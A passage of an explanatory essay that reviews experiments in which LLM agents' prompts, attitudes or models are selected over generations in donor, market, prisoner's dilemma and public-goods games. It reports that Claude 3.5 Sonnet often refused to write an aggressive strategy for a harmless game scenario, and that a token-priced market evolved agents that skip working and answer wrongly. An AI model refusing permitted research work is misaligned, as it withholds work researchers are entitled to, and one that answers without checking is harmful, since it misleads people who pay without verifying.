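Only agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous with any regularity. In each model's best run, the average share given away rose by 4.35% a generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Claude's results depended on how generous the first generation was. In the three runs where cooperation grew, the first agents gave away 50% to 54% of their units, and in the two where it didn't, they gave 44% and 47%. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a similar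 dependence in a shared-resource game, where populations of the larger models lasted longer when the agents were told to be altruistic rather than selfish.

The three models Vallinder and Hughes tested are long out of date, but the same question applies to any later experiment: how much of a change in generosity comes from selection, and how much from new agents rewriting the advice they receive? New agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from in the Claude run, and often less generous in the GPT-4o run. Suppose 12 agents give away 50% on average, the six survivors average 51%, and the six newcomers average 55%, which makes the new average 53%. Selection accounts for one point of the three-point rise, and the newcomers' tendency to make advice more generous when they rewrite it accounts for the other two. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out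 such a bias, although survivors were increasingly generous in six generations of the Claude run and only two of the GPT-4o run.

Every population ran on a single model, and no Claude population competed with a GPT-4o population, so selection among models did not cause the differences between the models.

### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates selection from biased copying. In each round, 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all answered the same arithmetic question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

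In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, while in another wrong answers were free but each token of output cost one unit. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one. They created its prompt by asking the model to rewrite that of one of the five most profitable survivors "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan their behavior to suit the market.

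The neutral condition had no money. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and rewrote the prompts of randomly chosen parents, so any consistent change had to come from the rewriting. They ran each condition ten times for 25 rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding agents with living descendants, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
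| Wrong answers cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

The neutral rise in accuracy was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it is large enough to matter. Rewriting probably tends to make prompts more elaborate, and more elaborate prompts lead the model to work through the problem. Without the neutral condition, selection would appear to account for the whole 57-point rise in the first market. The first market ended 27 points above the neutral runs, and the token market ended 57 points below them.

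These gaps are only rough measures of selection. The neutral runs replaced two agents per round, while the first market replaced only 0.74, so the neutral runs included more rewriting and may overstate how much of the first market's rise came from rewriting. The effect of rewriting on accuracy could also change as the prompts change. By the last rounds, the token market had produced prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and rewriting one of those might push accuracy in a different direction from rewriting the original prompt.

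The token market's fall to 10% accuracy is an experimental case of hitchhiking. No rule in that market penalised accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets long multiplications right mainly by writing out the steps, and the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Selection for short answers therefore also selected for wrong ones. Even at the end, the average agent spent 160 units to earn 100, so there was still pressure to write less.

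These agents count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's test, because the researchers' rules determined which prompts had successors. The wrong answers were unintended, like the breeders' poisonous potatoes. This kind of market needs customers who pay without checking. Pilgrim and colleagues say that poor agents are less likely to succeed where people verify the work, but that in some domains people can't or don't verify it.

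### Cooperators against aggressors

In other experiments, selection acts on strategies that a model has written in advance. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. They turned the strategies into code and built a population of 12 agents, each with one of these attitudes, in which every agent played every other.

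At each step, the simulation copies one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. This repeats until all 12 agents have the same attitude. The unit that spreads is the attitude, a set of 25 strategies from which the agent draws one for each match. If attitude did not affect scores, aggressors would take over in 33% of runs when they started as a third of the population and in 67% when they started as two thirds.

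*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models. With equal numbers at the start, cooperators won more often than either rival attitude in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. How often aggressors won is a better measure, because neutral strategies usually cooperated as much as cooperative ones. Aggressors won 2% to 27% of runs across the 12 combinations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest prompt, 2% of runs ended with aggressors, 49% with cooperators and 49% with neutrals, so once the aggressors had gone, cooperators and neutrals were about equally likely to win.

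Aggressors did better when they started with eight of the 12 places. The table gives the share of runs they won from that start, with no errors in play. In the "scenario" version, the prompt described the game as something like a trade negotiation. In the "refined" version, the model criticised its own strategy and rewrote it.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Direct prompt | Scenario | Refined |
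| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o (2025 benchmark) | 66% | 35% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025 benchmark) | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. The figures support this only in part. With the direct prompt, OpenAI's models fell from 66% to 22% between generations, a larger difference than between any two of the four newer models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, changing the prompt style changed the result from 12% to 59%. Zúñiga Bolívar also notes that each provider's model turned its own strategies into code, so differences in coding could be mistaken for differences in disposition.

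Errors helped aggressors. When each action had a 10% chance of flipping, aggressors with a two-thirds majority won 52% to 77% of the time, roughly what chance would give. Many cooperative strategies, such as Tit for Tat, copy the partner's last move, so a single accidental defection can start a series of retaliations.

The whole population here is one group, so there is no variance between groups, and cooperation can spread only if it benefits the cooperator. Repeated play makes this possible. In a balanced population built from Claude Sonnet 4.6's direct strategies, cooperative agents cooperate in about 74% of their rounds, and their partners cooperate with them at about the same rate. For aggressive agents, both figures are about 21%. The cooperation an agent receives rises one for one with the cooperation it gives, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1 in Hamilton's rule, without kinship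 or groups. Cooperative agents scored about 2.6 points a round and aggressive ones 1.6, so the simulation copied cooperative agents about 1.6 times as often.

### Groups of four and groups of 64

Reciprocity is harder in a large group, where players can't reward or punish a particular player. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each had an AI assistant. Each user had two "genes": which of three models wrote the assistant's strategy, and whether the user asked for a collective or a selfish strategy.

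In each generation the assistants played four games in randomly formed groups. Every user then compared payoffs with one other user and might copy that user's whole setup. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had done equally well and rose to at most 73% if the other had done far better. Each gene also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Each simulation ran for 2,000 generations and was repeated 100 times for each game and group size.

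The three games were a public goods game, in which the group shares a doubled pot equally; a collective-risk game, in which everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes; and a common-pool game, in which players harvest a stock that regrows more slowly if they take too much. Welfare is scaled from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4: collective setups, welfare | Groups of 64: collective setups, welfare |
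| --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40%, 65% | 11%, 4% |
| Collective risk | 18%, 57% | 9%, 23% |
| Common pool | 56%, 91% | 19%, 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish setups dominated all three games. In groups of four, collective setups did much better in the public goods and common-pool games. Willis and colleagues attribute this to group selection, because some small groups consist entirely of collective agents and earn far more than the rest.

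In the public goods game, each contributed point is doubled and divided among the group, so *b* is 2 and *c* is 1. Under the variance condition, contributors should then spread only if differences between groups make up more than half of the variance. That share is about a quarter in randomly formed groups of four and less than 2% in groups of 64, so unconditional contributors should lose ground even in groups of four. (In random groups the share is also roughly the fraction of the pot that returns to each contributor, so "group selection" and "getting some of one's own money back" describe the same effect.) Collective setups did end slightly below the 50% that random changes alone would produce. The shortfall may have been small partly because many collective strategies contribute only if enough others did so in the previous round, which concentrates their contributions in groups where others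 also contribute.

In the common-pool game, small groups also make greed less profitable. If the other three players always hold back, a player who always over-harvests depletes the stock so much that over 20 rounds it gains only about 15% more than it would by holding back. In a group of 64, the same behaviour gains about 97% more, because one player hardly affects the stock. In the collective-risk game, by contrast, selfish agents could benefit from others' contributions without causing a disaster, because only half the group needs to contribute and collective agents tended to contribute even when enough others already had.

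The choice of model sometimes mattered more than whether the prompt was collective or selfish. In the common-pool game with groups of four, setups using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ended with 84% of the population, 43% collective and 41% selfish. In this case, users who copy whatever earns most would mostly move to one developer's model while hardly changing what they ask it to do. The word "selfish" in the prompt also does not reliably predict behaviour, since groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still achieved good welfare in the public goods game.

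Agents need not mix at random. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* placed 50 GPT-4o agents in networks where each played only its neighbours, and copied and mutated their strategy prompts in English, French and Hindi for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every network and language, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure. A network that groups similar agents together increases the variance between neighbourhoods.

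### One table or several

In the experiments so far, instructions spread either alone or together with a choice of model. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) made the whole model the unit of selection. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, with a probability the researchers set in advance, a catastrophe destroys all their savings. The fair share is 2 units per round.

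Five models played 3,950 games against copies of themselves, other models and scripted partners. Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs to calculate which model would take over if agents copied those that earned more, but no agents copied others during the games.

Within one game, the player that contributes least always does better than the others, unless the catastrophe is certain to wipe out everyone. In a population of six, which forms a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, populations selected this way would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model were picked at random.

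Suppose one Qwen agent sits with five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always pay exactly the fair share. Qwen's missing payment leaves the fund at 118. With a 90% risk, each Gemini agent can expect to keep 2 of its remaining 20 units, and Qwen 2.2 of its 22. By saving 2 units Qwen has lost nearly 18, but it is the richest agent at the table, so the others copy it. In a population of 30 with one Qwen agent and random seating, most Gemini agents never meet it. They average about 16.9 units, and copying Qwen would be a bad idea. (In the actual games, such mixed tables still reached the target in 11 of 30 attempts.)

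The calculation for 30 agents favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, and the switch from Qwen to Gemini happened once the population reached seven or eight. At low risk, Qwen won in both population sizes. The winners changed when Huynh and colleagues made selection weak or removed one of the five models, so the results are better evidence of the effect of population size than of which model would win in a real market.

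Treating a model as the unit also assumes that its behaviour stays the same from one user to the next. Four of the five models were consistent in one respect, contributing about the same amount at every positive level of risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 21 of its 40 units even when there was no risk. But when the prompt added that only the agent's own cash mattered, that contribution fell to 0.3 units. By adding one sentence to the prompt, a user can therefore remove a trait that selection among models had favoured.

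### Where the benefit goes

The table shows how much of the variance lay between groups in the experiments where helping others meant giving something up. The figures for random groups are averages calculated from group and population size.

| Experiment | What spreads | Who competes | Variance between groups | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategy text | 12 agents in one population | None | Generosity grew in three of Claude's five runs |
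| Zúñiga Bolívar | Attitude | 12 agents, all playing one another | None | Aggressors mostly lost, unless they started ahead and errors were common |
| Willis and colleagues (2026) | Model and attitude | 512 users in groups of 4 | About 25% | Collective setups held on in two of three games |
| Willis and colleagues (2026) | Model and attitude | 512 users in groups of 64 | Under 2% | Selfish setups dominated |
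| Huynh and colleagues | Model | 6 agents at one table | None | The lowest contributor won |
| Huynh and colleagues | Model | 30 agents at random tables | About 14% | The fair-share model won at moderate and high risk |

Cooperation grew in two experimental designs with no variance between groups. In both, agents could see and respond to how others had behaved, so cooperators got back part of the benefit. Players in Huynh and colleagues' single-group game could also see everyone's contributions, but they had no chance to respond to those made in the last round, when Qwen stopped contributing.

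The variance condition assumes a fixed *b* and *c*, so it fits the collective-risk game poorly. In that game, a contribution is worth a great deal if it brings the fund up to the target and nothing otherwise. This explains how Gemini could win with only seven or eight agents, even though only 3% to 5% of the variance lies between tables. The 2 units that would have saved a table were worth nearly 18 to each player there.

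### Competition between teams

None of the populations in the table contained groups that reproduced or died out as groups. Huynh and colleagues cite one experiment that comes closer, by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues (2026). The agents' prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals and stayed prosocial when it acted on groups, as William Muir's experiments with hens would lead one to expect.

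*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a parent group of agents that can modify their own code produces a new group of the same size. Each new agent draws on its own history and the group's pooled experience. Because groups produce new groups, they can have fitness in the MLS-2 sense. Pooling experience also weakens selection inside a group by making its members more alike.

Rivalry can raise cooperation without any selection. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested an idea from research on people, that repeated meetings and competition between groups produce more cooperation together than either does alone. Six agents running on the same small model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one condition, all six played one another for their own scores. In another, they were split into two teams of three and played only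 members of the rival team. The combined condition had teams, but everyone played everyone. The table gives the share of rounds in which agents cooperated.

| Model | Repeated play | Rival teams | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models fit the idea. However, most of their extra cooperation was between teammates, who played each other in 6 of the 15 matches in the combined condition and in none of the matches in the condition with only rival teams. The average would therefore rise even if agents treated their opponents exactly as before. The researchers had also told the agents to maximise the team's score. Two teammates who cooperate earn 6 points between them, while one who exploits the other earns the team only 5, so cooperation was the better way to follow the instructions.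 The French laboratory game with competing pairs had the same weakness as evidence for group selection.

Tonini and Galke also measured first moves against opponents whose identity they had hidden. Qwen3 and Phi-4 again cooperated most in the combined condition, at 39% and 43%. In that condition, unlike in the contest between rival teams, an unknown opponent could have been a teammate, so this result doesn't show goodwill towards outsiders.

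### Remembered strategies and fixed weights

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most studied games, and language models' training data includes writing about it. In the 2025 benchmark, Willis and colleagues found that models wrote strategies in the style of game theory even when the prompt disguised the game as a diplomatic negotiation. Vallinder and Hughes warn that a particular game may be more heavily represented in one model's training data than in another's. When cooperators win such a tournament, the result partly reflects the model's training on the literature about why they do.

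Training also limits which variants exist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics sharing their findings, so Willis and colleagues changed the scenario to commercial engineering. Selection can't favour a strategy that no model in the experiment will write, though a model that refuses less often could supply it. The arithmetic market avoids the problem of remembered strategies because its agents had no strategic choices to make, but it tested only one model.

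Most of the other models were small and cheap, because simulations with hundreds of agents need thousands of strategies. Willis and colleagues also used low reasoning effort in their 2026 study to save money. More capable models may change the results in ways that are hard to predict. Letting a model revise its strategies raised aggressors' scores relative to cooperators' in all four of Zúñiga Bolívar's models, which suggests that better strategic thinking would not always favour cooperators.

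Willis and colleagues also chose the payoffs, and real users have other reasons for keeping a model. The simulation of 512 users leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, which would slow the spread of both selfish and collective setups. The researchers therefore present their results as a guide to which setups competition would favour, without predicting how long this would take.

Above all, none of these experiments changes a model's weights. New traits did develop step by step in the donor game and the market, but only in text that the next user could delete. A first-generation Claude strategy took a simple average of the last three donations in the chain, while one in the tenth generation weighted them 76%, 19% and 5% and added a separate rule for partners who gave very little. Huynh and colleagues' competitors did have different weights, but selection only sorted existing models,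 which had no altered descendants.

If a real company trained its next model on the transcripts of agents that had survived in the token market, the habit of answering without working could become part of the model's weights. An agent running on that model might then guess even when its prompt told it to check.
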